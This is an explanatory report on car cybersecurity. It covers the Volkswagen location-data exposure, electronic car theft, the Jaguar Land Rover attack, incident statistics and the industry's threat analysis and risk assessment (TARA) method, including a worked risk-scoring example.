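The researchers told KARR's maker about the flaw in January 2025. The company took some early steps to reduce the danger but did not release a fix for all affected cars until 20 July 2026, 18 months later and shortly before the researchers were due to present their findings at DEF CON. Malwarebytes contrasts this with Subaru's overnight fix. The comparison is a little unfair, because changing a server is easier than changing software in two million cars, and each KARR owner still has to install the update, which owners who have never heard of the device are unlikely to do.

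Acrisure, the company that sells KARR, called the real-world risk low. It is partly right, because a thief has to come within Bluetooth range of each car, or get a hostile app onto a phone near it, whereas the intruder at Subaru could have targeted cars across a whole country remotely. But the overall risk also depends on how many cars are affected and how long the flaw will last in those whose owners never update them. Carmakers can do little about it, because they did not choose the connection and often do not know which of their cars have it.

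### A broader count of car flaws

The contests that Wang and colleagues ran in China give a broader sample than published cases, which researchers choose for being striking. Many of the flaws found there were also in online services. Of the 649 confirmed flaws, 37.8% were in cloud platforms (the carmakers' servers) and 32.0% were in entertainment systems. Each car connected to an average of 5.1 cloud platforms. Wang and colleagues blame much of the trouble on inconsistent standards and poor control of permissions where manufacturers joined these platforms together.

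The most common type of flaw was a failure of authorisation, with 236 cases. These included 135 in which an outsider could reach something that should have been restricted and 75 involving weak passwords. Some phone apps relied on the VIN alone to authorise a command. The study concludes that the industry's main problem is neglecting basic precautions rather than being unable to stop advanced attacks, and the Subaru and Kia cases support this.

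They sorted the flaws by the harm that each could cause, and many flaws count under more than one heading:

| Threat | Share of the 649 flaws |
|---|---|
| Breach of private data | 84.1% |
| Control hijacking | 38.1% |
| Ransomware | 27.1% |
| System damage | 8.3% |
| Unauthorised unlocking | 2.3% |
| Driving accident | 1.5% |

The flaws put data at risk more than twice as often as they risked control hijacking, but hijacking is only one kind of control takeover. If the term covers anything done to the victim's property, it also includes damage, unlocking, and ransomware, which locks up a system or its data until the owner pays. By the codes in the paper's table, 497 flaws (77%) threatened some form of control, and the other 152 threatened only data. Counted this way, data was still at risk more often than control, but not by much.

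These codes are only approximate. They mark 176 of the 245 server flaws as a possible way in for ransomware, which seems too many. On the other hand, the table probably understates the number of flaws that could open a door. All 15 flaws it marks for unauthorised unlocking involve relaying or repeating a radio signal, such as the one from a key. No server flaw has that mark, even though researchers unlocked cars through servers in every case from Subaru onwards.

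Wang and colleagues also rated each flaw's risk by combining how easy the attack was with how much harm it could do. They rated 55.2% of the flaws low, 34.1% medium and 9.3% high. The remaining nine were critical, and four of those were in cloud platforms. Flaws were critical mainly because they affected every car of a brand or model, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Wang and colleagues did not break the ratings down by threat, so the ratings don't show whether flaws that gave control were worse than those that exposed data. They do suggest that a defender should ask how many cars a flaw affects before asking which kind of harm it does.

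This sample has its own biases. After finding a flaw, a team had to repeat the attack on a second car of the same model, one it had no legitimate access to. That tests well whether an attack works, but prizes and a short deadline favour flaws that a team can find quickly. More than half the cars and most of the contestants came from China. Counting flaws also gives one that exposes a single car's call history the same weight as one that unlocks every car of a brand.

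## Volkswagen's exposed location records, 2024

In 2024, Cariad, the Volkswagen group's software company, left the location records of about 800,000 electric cars accessible to strangers for several months. The records gave no way to unlock a door or start a motor, whereas at Subaru one employee's account gave access to both a year of location history and the door locks. The Volkswagen case shows how much harm exposed data could do when an attacker has no control over the cars.

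### What was open, and for how long

The news magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, disclosed the exposure on 27 December 2024. The affected cars were Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas whose owners had registered for online services. About 300,000 were in Germany, and most of the rest were elsewhere in northern and western Europe.

CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), a DPA news agency story, reports precise positions for 460,000 cars. Electrek's *Massive data leak at Volkswagen exposes 800,000 EV drivers* (2024) gives 466,000. Der Spiegel found that positions were accurate to within ten centimetres for Volkswagens and Seats but only to within ten kilometres for Audis and Skodas, according to Digitpatrox's *Customer data from 800,000 electric cars and owners exposed online*, a repost of a BleepingComputer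 article.

Ten centimetres is the precision of the coordinates Cariad recorded, which ran to six decimal places. An ordinary car's satellite receiver is often off by a few metres, so the true accuracy was probably closer to the five metres of Subaru's records.

The error dated from the summer of 2024, according to Carscoops' *Massive VW Data Leak Exposed 800,000 EV Owners’ Movements*. An anonymous whistleblower found it using freely available software. According to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, Cariad had left a file from one of its internal programs open to the internet, and the file contained the keys to the company's Amazon cloud storage. Linus Neumann, the club's spokesman, compared this to hiding a "huge bunch of keys" under a doormat far too small for them.

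The storage held several terabytes of location data. According to an opinion piece from heise online, the finders could also extract more than 600,000 customer records, some with an email address, date of birth and home address. The club notified Cariad on 26 November, and Cariad closed the access the same day. The club also informed the authorities and gave the company 30 days before making the findings public.

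### Volkswagen's reply

Volkswagen said that the error had not affected passwords or payment data, that customers did not need to do anything, and that the Chaos Computer Club never had access to the cars themselves. The club's summary, *Wir wissen wo dein Auto steht* (2024) ("We know where your car is parked"), mentions only movement data and owners' contact details. The error seems to have exposed data without giving access to the cars' controls.

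Volkswagen also said, less convincingly, that the club had needed "a high level of expertise" and a lot of time to get past several protections. Der Spiegel thought bored teenagers could have reached the data without much difficulty. They may have been describing different parts of the work, since finding the file took only free software, while matching movements to names meant combining sets of data. Either way, the difficulty offers limited protection, because one skilled person can copy everything and whoever receives the copy needs much less skill.

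Volkswagen also stressed that it had pseudonymised the car data, replacing owners' names with codes. This protects people only while the list matching codes to names stays out of reach, and the people who found the data could get both the records and the list. Even without the list, a car that spends every night outside the same house is easy to connect with whoever lives there.

### What a history of parking places reveals

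More detailed accounts of the leak describe a log of where cars stopped. BornCity's *VW data leak*, a blog's summary of the German reports, says a car sent its exact position whenever the driver switched off the electric drive. Cariad therefore knew where people parked, but not necessarily which roads they took. Digital Trends' *Location data for 800,000 cars exposed online for months* instead describes the leak as showing cars' positions in real time.

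A single position shows where a car was at one moment but not why it was there. A car outside a clinic might belong to a patient, a nurse or someone shopping nearby. A location history narrows the possibilities by showing which visits repeat. The place where the car spends its nights is probably the owner's home, and where it spends weekdays is probably work. An hour at the clinic every Tuesday suggests treatment. It also suggests where the car will be next Tuesday, which is more useful to a stalker than where it was last week.

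Der Spiegel tested this on two politicians, with their permission. Nadja Weippert is a mayor and the Greens' data protection spokesperson in Lower Saxony's state parliament. Her car's records included the town hall and her physical therapist, according to Motor1's *VW Group location data exposed*. Markus Grübel, a member of the German parliament's defence committee, appeared in the data under the nickname "Kussi". His car had stopped at a military barracks and at his father's retirement home.

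Weippert had looked at the privacy information before switching on the Volkswagen app, but the results still shocked her. Techdirt's *Whoops* quotes Der Spiegel as saying that she faces hostility and threats as a politician. A list of her regular stops is therefore a safety problem as well as an embarrassment.

With records from a whole fleet, a spy or blackmailer can also pick a place and find out who goes there. Der Spiegel's examples included identifying the owners of cars that regularly parked outside a prison, a brothel or an addiction clinic. The data included cars from the parking garage of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, and from the US air base at Ramstein. The club warned that the records could identify the security services' suppliers, employees and cover organisations. The records also covered 35 electric patrol cars belonging to the Hamburg police. Anyone in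 the street can see a patrol car stop, but months of recorded stops could reveal which places the police visit and when.

### Exposure and theft

Data is exposed when someone with no right to it could take it, and stolen when someone does. Volkswagen's data was indisputably exposed. At least one copy also left Cariad's storage before the company knew of the problem, since *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, Flüpke and Kreil's presentation at the club's annual congress, used data they had received from the source of the leak. Strictly speaking, that is exfiltration, because neither the whistleblower nor the club was entitled to the records, though they used their access to get the security flaw fixed.

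There is no evidence that criminals or spies took the data. Volkswagen said that nobody except the club had accessed it. Cariad said only that it had no evidence of access by others or of misuse. Cariad's wording is safer because anyone using the company's own keys might have looked much like the company's own software, so a search for intruders could only be as good as the storage service's logs.

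The Volkswagen case, like the Jeep demonstration, therefore shows what an outsider could have done, and neither is a known crime. But a lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no attack happened for data theft than for hijacking. Owners would not notice that someone had copied their parking history, whereas a driver who loses power on a highway knows that something has gone wrong, even if the cause looks mechanical.

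### Why a data leak can be worse than a takeover

A software update could make the Jeep safe again, but Cariad's repair could only prevent further copying of the location data. Volkswagen said customers did not need to do anything, but there was little they could do, because a record of where someone parked can't be replaced like a password or card number. The heise online opinion piece makes a similar objection to Volkswagen's reassurance about passwords and payments, arguing that the location data was much more sensitive.

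The loss is permanent, though some of the data stays useful longer than the rest. Police can change a patrol route within a day, and families eventually move house, but evidence of a visit to an addiction clinic may be useful to a blackmailer for decades.

Victims may also never find out that their data was exposed. Weippert learned what her car had recorded because journalists showed her. If a stalker had used the same records to wait outside her therapist's office, she might have had no reason to suspect the car.

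The keys in one file gave access to a whole fleet's records, so a thief could copy every driver's history at once and decide later whom to target. Servers can also expose commands to many cars, as Kia's did, but unlocking a car is useful only to someone near it. The main exception would be a command that shut down many cars at once.

### Why it can be milder

Cariad's mistake caused no crashes. Location data can injure someone only if somebody acts on it, for example by sending a blackmail letter or waiting outside a house. Doing so takes effort and risks arrest, and it gives the victim or the police a chance to intervene. A driver whose brakes fail at speed may have no chance to prevent a crash. Most of the 800,000 owners probably had nothing in their records that a criminal would bother to use.

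For a typical driver, then, losing control of the car is far worse than having a parking history exposed. The comparison changes for people someone is already looking for, and a large leak will include some of them. If only one owner in 10,000 had a stalker or a violent former partner, that would be 80 people in a fleet of this size. The thief doesn't have to be the person who would act on the data, because it can be sold. A defender who treats every data leak as less urgent than every takeover, or who considers only the average victim, would overlook these people.

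### No known fine by August 2026

LfD Niedersachsen, the data protection authority in Volkswagen's home state of Lower Saxony, took up the case. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*, calls the exposure a breach of personal data protection and says the authority was investigating it with great care.

The authority's next report, LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, came out in August 2026. Its chapter on fines describes penalties totaling about €705,000 for 2025, none of them for the Volkswagen exposure or for poor data security. This does not clear the company, because the authority can also issue warnings, and some of its 2025 fines came from cases opened in earlier years.

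Two larger fines against Volkswagen concern other matters. The authority fined the company €1.1 million in 2022 over research drives, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022). In 2023 it fined the company €4.3 million for failing to give employees enough information, but a court in Hanover overturned the fine. The public prosecutor had to withdraw an appeal because a signature was missing, according to 2B Advice's *Volkswagen successfully defends itself against high GDPR fine and warnings* (2025).

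### Collecting less

Neumann thought the main problem was that Volkswagen had collected the data at all and stored it for so long, and that poor security only made this worse. Collecting less data protects drivers even when every other defence fails, because there is less to steal. It also limits what carmakers can sell. Carscoops mentions an earlier New York Times investigation which found that General Motors and other carmakers had sold driving data to insurers, raising some customers' premiums.

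European law already includes the principles of minimising data and limiting how long companies store it. In a written question titled *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, Złotowski (2025), a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether Volkswagen had complied with these principles.

Cariad defended the collection, saying that it used the data to improve batteries and software and that digital and personalised functions could not work without it. Some of these functions do need data. For example, an app cannot help an owner find a parked car unless the car reports its location. But the app needs only the latest position, and it is hard to see why battery research would need months of exact addresses.

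A modest reduction in the precision of location records, whatever the reason for it, protected Audi and Skoda drivers after Cariad's security had failed. Der Spiegel considered these records less of a problem because they were accurate only to ten kilometres, roughly the precision of a coordinate with one decimal place instead of six. The keys were just as exposed, but a thief would have learned which town a driver was in rather than which clinic.

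However, a carmaker that collects less location data and deletes old records still has to stop strangers from unlocking its cars. The gateway that protects a car's brakes does not protect files in cloud storage. Better logins help against both data theft and hijacking, but a carmaker with a limited budget has to choose between collecting less data and strengthening the gateway.

It is unclear whether Volkswagen has reduced its collection of location data since the leak. According to the Lower Saxony authority's 2024 report, the company planned to start collecting short clips of camera and sensor data from some customers' cars from 2025 to improve its driver-assistance systems. The authority said that, as far as it knew, the plan was unrelated to the leak.

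Under the plan, cars would send clips only after defined events such as emergency braking or a sudden swerve, and only if the user had agreed. That is more selective than recording every stop, although camera images can also capture people who have not agreed. The regulators involved accepted that the clips could make driving safer, but had not finished their legal assessment by the end of 2024.

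## What criminals gain from attacking cars

No known crime has used the flaws researchers found in the Jeep or at Subaru, or the records that Volkswagen's software company left exposed. But criminals do attack cars and carmakers, and most of them want money. Thieves take control of parked cars to sell them. Extortionists usually attack the companies that make, sell or service cars rather than the cars themselves.

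### Electronic car theft

Which?'s *Keyless tech is contributing to wave in car thefts say insurers* describes relay theft, in which one thief stands near the car and another stands near its key, which is usually inside the owner's house. Their equipment passes the key's radio signal to the car, which responds as if the owner were beside it. In CAN injection, a thief connects a device to the car's internal wiring and sends false commands over the CAN bus to disable the locks and alarm.

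Both methods take control of the car, and neither requires information about the owner. Thieves also often jam a car's location tracker, according to GB News' *New driving laws will crack down on keyless car thefts*, so they want less data to leave the car. Having to be near the car is no obstacle, because a thief has to go to it anyway.

Estimates of how common these thefts are vary. According to *Keyless crimes make up 58 per cent of all car thefts* (Jervis, 2025), the Crime Survey for England and Wales attributes 58% of car thefts in the year to March 2024 to criminals who copied or manipulated a key's signal. The statistics agency ONS bases the survey on interviews, and victims who didn't see the theft may be guessing how the thief got in. The Metropolitan Police estimated 40% overall and 60% in London. The tracking company Tracker reports that 97% of the cars it recovered in 2024 were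 taken without the key, but people who pay for a tracker probably own more desirable cars than most.

British police recorded more than 133,000 car thefts in 2024 (Fletcher, 2026, *Car Theft Statistics in the UK*). If 40% of those thefts were electronic, which is the lower estimate, that would be about 53,000 electronic thefts in a year.

Most of these thieves do not need to understand the technology, because they can buy devices that use it. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft device being sold online for £20k* cites a BBC report that equipment for stealing keyless cars is available to gangs for more than £20,000. The trade in CAN injection devices came to light after thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 from Ian Tabor, a car security researcher. The Drive's *Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring* reports that Tabor noticed the car had logged a burst of faults just before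 the theft. He then found devices on sale for up to $5,400 that supposedly worked on more than a dozen makes, and bought one to study.

The person who steals the car earns little from it. *Keyless cars twice as likely to be stolen as non-keyless models* cites research by the insurer Direct Line, which found that thieves typically receive about 1.25% of a car's value, or £500 for a £40,000 car. At that rate, a thief working alone would have to steal 40 such cars to pay for a £20,000 device. Most of the profit presumably goes to whoever owns the equipment and sells the cars. This fits the view of Thatcham Research, the insurance industry's vehicle research centre, that organised gangs commit most UK vehicle thefts.

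Until 2026, British law banned using these devices for theft but not possessing them. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and makes it an offence to make, possess, import, adapt or supply them. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* adds that police can now enter premises to search for stolen vehicles that someone has tracked electronically. The device offences carry a maximum prison sentence of five years.

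The Act puts the burden of proof on the suspect, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026). Someone caught with a device has to show a legitimate purpose, which could include law enforcement, authorised security testing or vehicle development, according to NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*. Police can therefore arrest a suspect before a car is stolen. The law doesn't make cars harder to steal, and it is too early to know whether it has reduced thefts.

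### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The costliest known attack on a carmaker hit its company computers, not its cars. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems on 31 August 2025 in response to the intrusion. Two days later, in its first public notice, *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), JLR said the attack had "severely disrupted" sales and production.

JLR's main British plants stopped production for about five weeks and resumed limited production in early October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyberattacks by their economic impact, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It said the attack had affected more than 5,000 British organisations and appeared to be the most economically damaging cyberattack in the country's history. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff.

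The centre's estimate comes from a model, not from JLR's accounts. The centre assumed that each week of the halt cost JLR's British factories £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, or about £540 million over five weeks. Most of the remaining cost comes from the slow return to full production and from losses at suppliers. The centre made the estimate in October 2025, so it had to assume that full production would return in early January. The estimate excludes losses abroad.

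It is not clear whether the intruders reached the factory machinery. The Cyber Monitoring Centre thought the shutdown suggested a serious risk that they had or would, but considered major damage there unlikely given the restart in October. A company may have to stop production to contain an intruder who has not yet reached the production line, and in that case the attackers have still caused a loss of availability.

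The attackers also took data. JLR at first had no evidence that anyone had stolen customer information. Later in September it said that the attack had affected some data and that it was informing regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover admits data has been compromised in cyber attack*. In a letter dated 23 July 2026, almost 11 months after the attack, JLR told American staff that the intruder had gained access to employment records, which might include passport, Social Security or health insurance numbers (*Communication re Cyber Incident*, 2026). It had found no evidence that anyone had published or misused them.

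A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility for the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) and allegedly took 350 gigabytes of data, including source code, according to teiss' *Jaguar Land Rover admits sensitive employee data exposed in cyber incident*. The claim of responsibility now looks doubtful, because the New York Times reported in June 2026 that investigators blamed Russian hackers (also published as The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit*, 2026). A second hacker, from Jordan, had separately broken into some of JLR's networks, according to Сизов's *Російські хакери стояли за зламом Jaguar Land Rover* (2026), so more than one party may have had a chance to copy files.

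### Extortion or sabotage?

The attack on JLR looked like extortion at first. The hackers encrypted the company's data, warned it not to contact the British authorities and promised to be in touch within 72 hours, according to InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the New York Times report. JLR called in the authorities anyway and never received a demand for money.

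British investigators suspect that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover was meant to cause economic damage. The hackers had been inside the network for months and struck just before a major launch of new models. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that experts also pointed to the unfamiliar ransomware and to efforts to hide who was responsible. Investigators were still trying to find out whether the Russian state had ordered or tolerated the attack.

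The evidence suggests sabotage, but an extortionist would also want to strike when a halt would cost the most. The hackers may have planned to demand a ransom but been deterred when JLR brought in the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency. Whatever their motive, they apparently earned nothing from JLR. Yet their attack cost the country about as much as a year of vehicle theft, which the defence think tank RUSI puts at no less than £1.77 billion, according to Fletcher. The cost to victims is therefore a poor guide to what attackers gain.

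Other extortionists do ask for money, and some use stolen data to pressure companies. The security company Halcyon reports that the ransomware group Everest claimed in January 2026 to have taken about 900 gigabytes of internal data from a global carmaker. Such claims call for some caution because a group that wants a ransom has reason to exaggerate.

At least one group has held cars to ransom. Upstream's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) reports that in mid-2025, attackers used a phone app to reach a system that sends remote commands to cars. They locked the owners out, took control of functions such as the ignition and door locks, and demanded payment to restore access. Upstream's announcement doesn't give the make or number of cars, so the scale is unclear. The attack had much the same effect as the ones Curry's group had demonstrated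 on Kias, and the attackers did not need control of the steering or brakes to demand a ransom.

### What counts of incidents include

Two security companies, Upstream and VicOne, publish regular counts of attacks on the car industry. Both sell protection to that industry, so they benefit if attacks seem common. Upstream's investors include BMW, Hyundai and Volvo Group.

Upstream's *Automotive & Smart Mobility Global Cybersecurity Report 2026* (slides, March 2026) sorts the 494 publicly reported incidents of 2025 by type of harm. The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can cause several harms.

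| Harm | Share of 494 incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data or privacy breach | 68% |
| Disruption of services or business | 34% |
| Control of systems | 22% |
| Fraud | 12% |
| Location tracking | 9% |
| Policy violations | 4% |

Data breaches appear three times as often as incidents in which someone gained control of a system. However, deliberate disruption by an attacker, as at JLR, is also a form of control takeover. Researchers rather than criminals carried out about 143 of the incidents (29%). That is more than the roughly 109 in which someone gained control of a system, so many of those could have been demonstrations.

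VicOne counted 610 incidents in 2025, and its *Crossroads* discusses the Nissan Leaf demonstration as one of them. For January to October of that year, the company estimated losses of $6.6 billion from leaked data, $2.5 billion from system downtime and $302 million from ransomware. It presents these figures as a sign that attackers now want disruption as well as data. Estimated downtime losses did rise, from $1.9 billion in all of 2024, but leaked data still made up 70% of the 2025 total.

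These estimates are hard to reconcile with the JLR attack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate of £1.9 billion for that attack is about $2.5 billion, roughly what VicOne estimated for downtime across the world's car industry. The centre included suppliers' losses and losses it expected after October, which VicOne may not have done. Even so, the match suggests that at least one figure is badly wrong, or that the two measure quite different things.

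VicOne's (2026) latest count sorts incidents by the system affected rather than by harm. It recorded 477 incidents from April to June 2026, up from 405 in the previous quarter. Of these, 230 affected companies' ordinary computer systems, 168 affected systems inside vehicles, and only 18 affected the servers behind connected cars. Upstream, by contrast, found that telematics and cloud systems played a part in 67% of its incidents in 2025. Differences in classification probably explain much of that gap. VicOne also recorded more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but it warns that changes between quarters may partly reflect which incidents become public.

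Data breaches are overrepresented in public counts because companies often have to disclose them. In September 2025, JLR had to tell regulators about a breach, and its letter to American staff is on the Massachusetts government's website. Ransomware groups also announce their thefts to pressure victims. Drivers have no similar duty to report a car that behaves strangely.

Car theft shows how much these counts can miss. Upstream lists remote keyless entry as a route of attack in 2% of its incidents, about ten cases worldwide, yet thieves in Britain alone probably steal tens of thousands of cars a year by electronic means. Both figures can be right, because Upstream counts reported incidents rather than victims, and police record a stolen car as a theft rather than a cyberattack. But anyone who used such a count to decide whether criminals prefer data or control would miss the most common way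 they take control of cars.

### A model of criminal incentives

A simple model helps explain which attacks criminals choose:

**Expected gain = (resale or ransom value × chance of success) − effort − risk of arrest**

All the terms must be in the same unit, such as pounds. Effort includes equipment as well as time. The risk of arrest is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how much the punishment would cost the criminal.

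Car theft does well on this test. Suppose a gang pays £20,000 for a device, succeeds in eight attempts out of ten and sells each £40,000 car for £10,000. Each attempt brings in £8,000 on average. The thief who takes the car gets £500, so the gang recovers the cost of the device by the third attempt. The success rate and sale price are illustrative, but the gang would still profit if both were much lower, because it can reuse the device.

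Under the new law, a thief who earns £500 a car risks up to five years in prison just for carrying the device. The thief therefore faces the greatest risk despite having the least to gain, and a gang may recruit someone else. The law may affect the gang's profits more if it makes devices scarcer and more expensive.

Stolen data is a less certain source of money than a stolen car. A thief can sell a car to many people, but often the only buyer who will pay much for stolen company files is the company that wants to keep them secret, and it may refuse. But one intrusion can yield the records of thousands of people, and the attacker can work from a country that won't make an arrest. A criminal with many potential victims can make money even if most of them never pay. An attacker who also locks a company's systems gives it a second reason to pay. Backups can restore the locked files, but they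 can't make the stolen copies secret again.

Interfering remotely with a car's driving gives criminals almost nothing to resell. A crash lowers the car's value, and whoever caused it remotely cannot collect the car. Such attacks also take a lot of effort, as the Jeep and Leaf attacks showed, and if someone died, the police would treat the case as a possible murder. A criminal could demand a ransom by threatening to disable moving cars, but locking owners out, as the group did in 2025, applies similar pressure with less work and less risk of a murder charge. The model is therefore consistent with the lack of any confirmed malicious takeover of a moving private car.

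The effort an attack takes is the factor most likely to change. CAN injection must have required considerable skill until someone built a device that does it and sold it to unskilled thieves. Someone could build a similar device for attacking steering or brakes, but few criminals would buy it because they couldn't sell a crashed car.

Criminals therefore go after whatever they can turn into money, whether that is data or control. They can profit from a parked car by stealing it, and from a carmaker by stealing its secrets or disrupting its operations. Their interest in an AI agent would depend on whether it can reach a bank account, a confidential file or nothing of value.

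### Motives other than money

The model leaves out stalkers, spies and saboteurs, because they do not need a buyer. A stalker may want one person's location history, which would sell for little. A spy might want to know who parks at an intelligence agency, which Volkswagen's records could have revealed. If the JLR hackers wanted to harm the British economy, they succeeded without a ransom.

Letting "value" mean anything an attacker wants would cover such motives, but the model would then predict very little, because a defender would first have to know who the attacker was. Money is a reasonable guide to the threat for ordinary drivers, but a poor one for a politician, a person hiding from a violent former partner or a carmaker that a hostile state might want to damage.

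Sabotage could also affect many ordinary drivers. According to longform.social, an attack on the Russian car alarm company Delta in January 2026 disabled the app controls of hundreds of thousands of vehicles, and full recovery took almost two weeks. PCA Cyber Security's *Automotive Cybersecurity News Q1 2026* (2026) describes the owners as stranded. But PCA sells security to carmakers, and losing an app is less serious than losing the use of a car, so the number of people who could not drive may have been smaller than the number who lost the app. The attack still shows that someone can disrupt a whole fleet through one company's servers without interfering with any car's steering or brakes.

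## How the car industry's standard ranks threats

A carmaker has to decide which attacks to prevent before it knows who will attack, so it can't rely on criminals' likely profits alone. The industry's usual method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Analysts rate how much harm an attack would do and how easy it would be, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The main reference for TARA is ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the international standard known as ISO/SAE 21434. Nassi and colleagues have since adapted TARA to AI assistants.

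The standard orders data theft and control takeover by their ratings, so neither always comes first. An easier method of attack or a different way of scoring can reverse the order. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) note in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard sets out what to assess but not how. It fixes the steps and the names of the levels, but its points and risk matrix are examples that a company may replace.

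### From an asset to a risk value

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's headlamp example. The analyst defines the system and its boundaries, then lists its assets, meaning anything that has value or contributes to value. One asset is the message that controls the lamps, and the property to protect is its integrity.

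A damage scenario describes harm to a road user. For example, if the headlamps go out at night and the car hits a tree, the analyst rates the impact as severe. The threat scenario is the cause of that harm, here a forged message that switches the lamps off.

The analyst then traces an attack path, the sequence of actions that would carry out the threat. An attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and uses it to send false signals, which the gateway passes on to the lamps' switch. This path has medium feasibility, which combined with the severe impact gives a risk value of 4. If several paths lead to the same threat, analysts normally rate the threat by the easiest one.

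Finally, the company decides whether to avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with better protection, share it (for example, through insurance) or retain it. If it shares the risk, or retains it because of an assumption, it records its reasons so that it can check later whether they still hold.

### Four kinds of harm

Analysts rate harm in four categories and on four levels. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, give the criteria, which come to roughly this:

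| | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries | No real effect | No noticeable loss of function | Data not sensitive and hard to link to a person |
| Moderate | Light or moderate injuries | Inconvenient, easily overcome | A function partly degraded | Sensitive but hard to link, or not sensitive but easy to link |
| Major | Severe injuries, survival probable | Substantial, but the victim can recover | An important function lost or impaired | Highly sensitive but hard to link, or sensitive and easy to link |
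| Severe | Survival uncertain, or death | Catastrophic, perhaps beyond recovery | A core function lost or impaired | Highly sensitive and easy to link |

Under the standard, companies rate harm to road users. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) explains that this should help different companies reach similar results. A company may also rate harm to others, including itself, but the basic ratings leave out losses like the £1.9 billion cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

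Analysts could disagree about how the privacy criteria apply to a case like Volkswagen's, in which outsiders could link location records to names. They would rate the harm major if they considered the records sensitive, but severe if they considered them highly sensitive because some showed visits to clinics.

### Points for difficulty

The standard defines attack feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack path successfully, and offers three example methods for rating it. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the values:

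| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

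Elapsed time includes finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity is the access the attacker can get and how long it lasts. Harder attacks score more points, so a total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The standard's example matrix, as Marques and colleagues give it, then converts the two ratings into a risk value:

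| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### A worked example: the telematics unit

Suppose a carmaker considers three attacks on its telematics unit and the servers that send it commands: stealing a driver's location history, unlocking the doors remotely to steal belongings, and interfering with the brakes at speed. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from any manufacturer.

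| | Location history | Unlocking | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Major (privacy) | Moderate (financial) | Severe (safety) |
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
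| Total | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Very low |
| **Risk value** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The first two columns assume a weak login like Subaru's. Unlocking takes longer because Shah and Curry needed two more weeks to get from owners' data to the door locks, and a thief has to be near the car when it opens. The time for the brakes is based on the "several months" the Jeep study took, although that attack could disable the brakes only at low speed.

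The attack that could kill someone ranks last. Xie and Wang report that companies in practice reduce risks rated medium or above, and in their version of the matrix, severe harm with very low feasibility is a "low" risk. A company following that practice would strengthen protection of location data and door locks but might leave the brakes as they were.

The braking attack moves up the list quickly if it becomes cheaper:

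| Change to the braking attack | Points | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Attackers can develop it within a month | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Someone publishes the method, so a copy takes up to a week | 11 | High | 5 |
| The method is public, but the carmaker makes access difficult | 21 | Low | 3 |

If the attack takes one month of work instead of six, its score drops by 13 points and the brakes rank level with location history. Publishing the attack then moves the brakes to first place, although the car has not changed. Closing a remote route, as the mobile carrier did for the Jeep, lowers the risk again.

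The result depends heavily on the steep time scale. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) prints a gentler scale, with only 4 points for up to six months. That scale would give the original braking attack 14 points and a risk value of 4. But Xie and Wang's table also gives 17 points for up to six months, so the standard probably uses the steeper scale.

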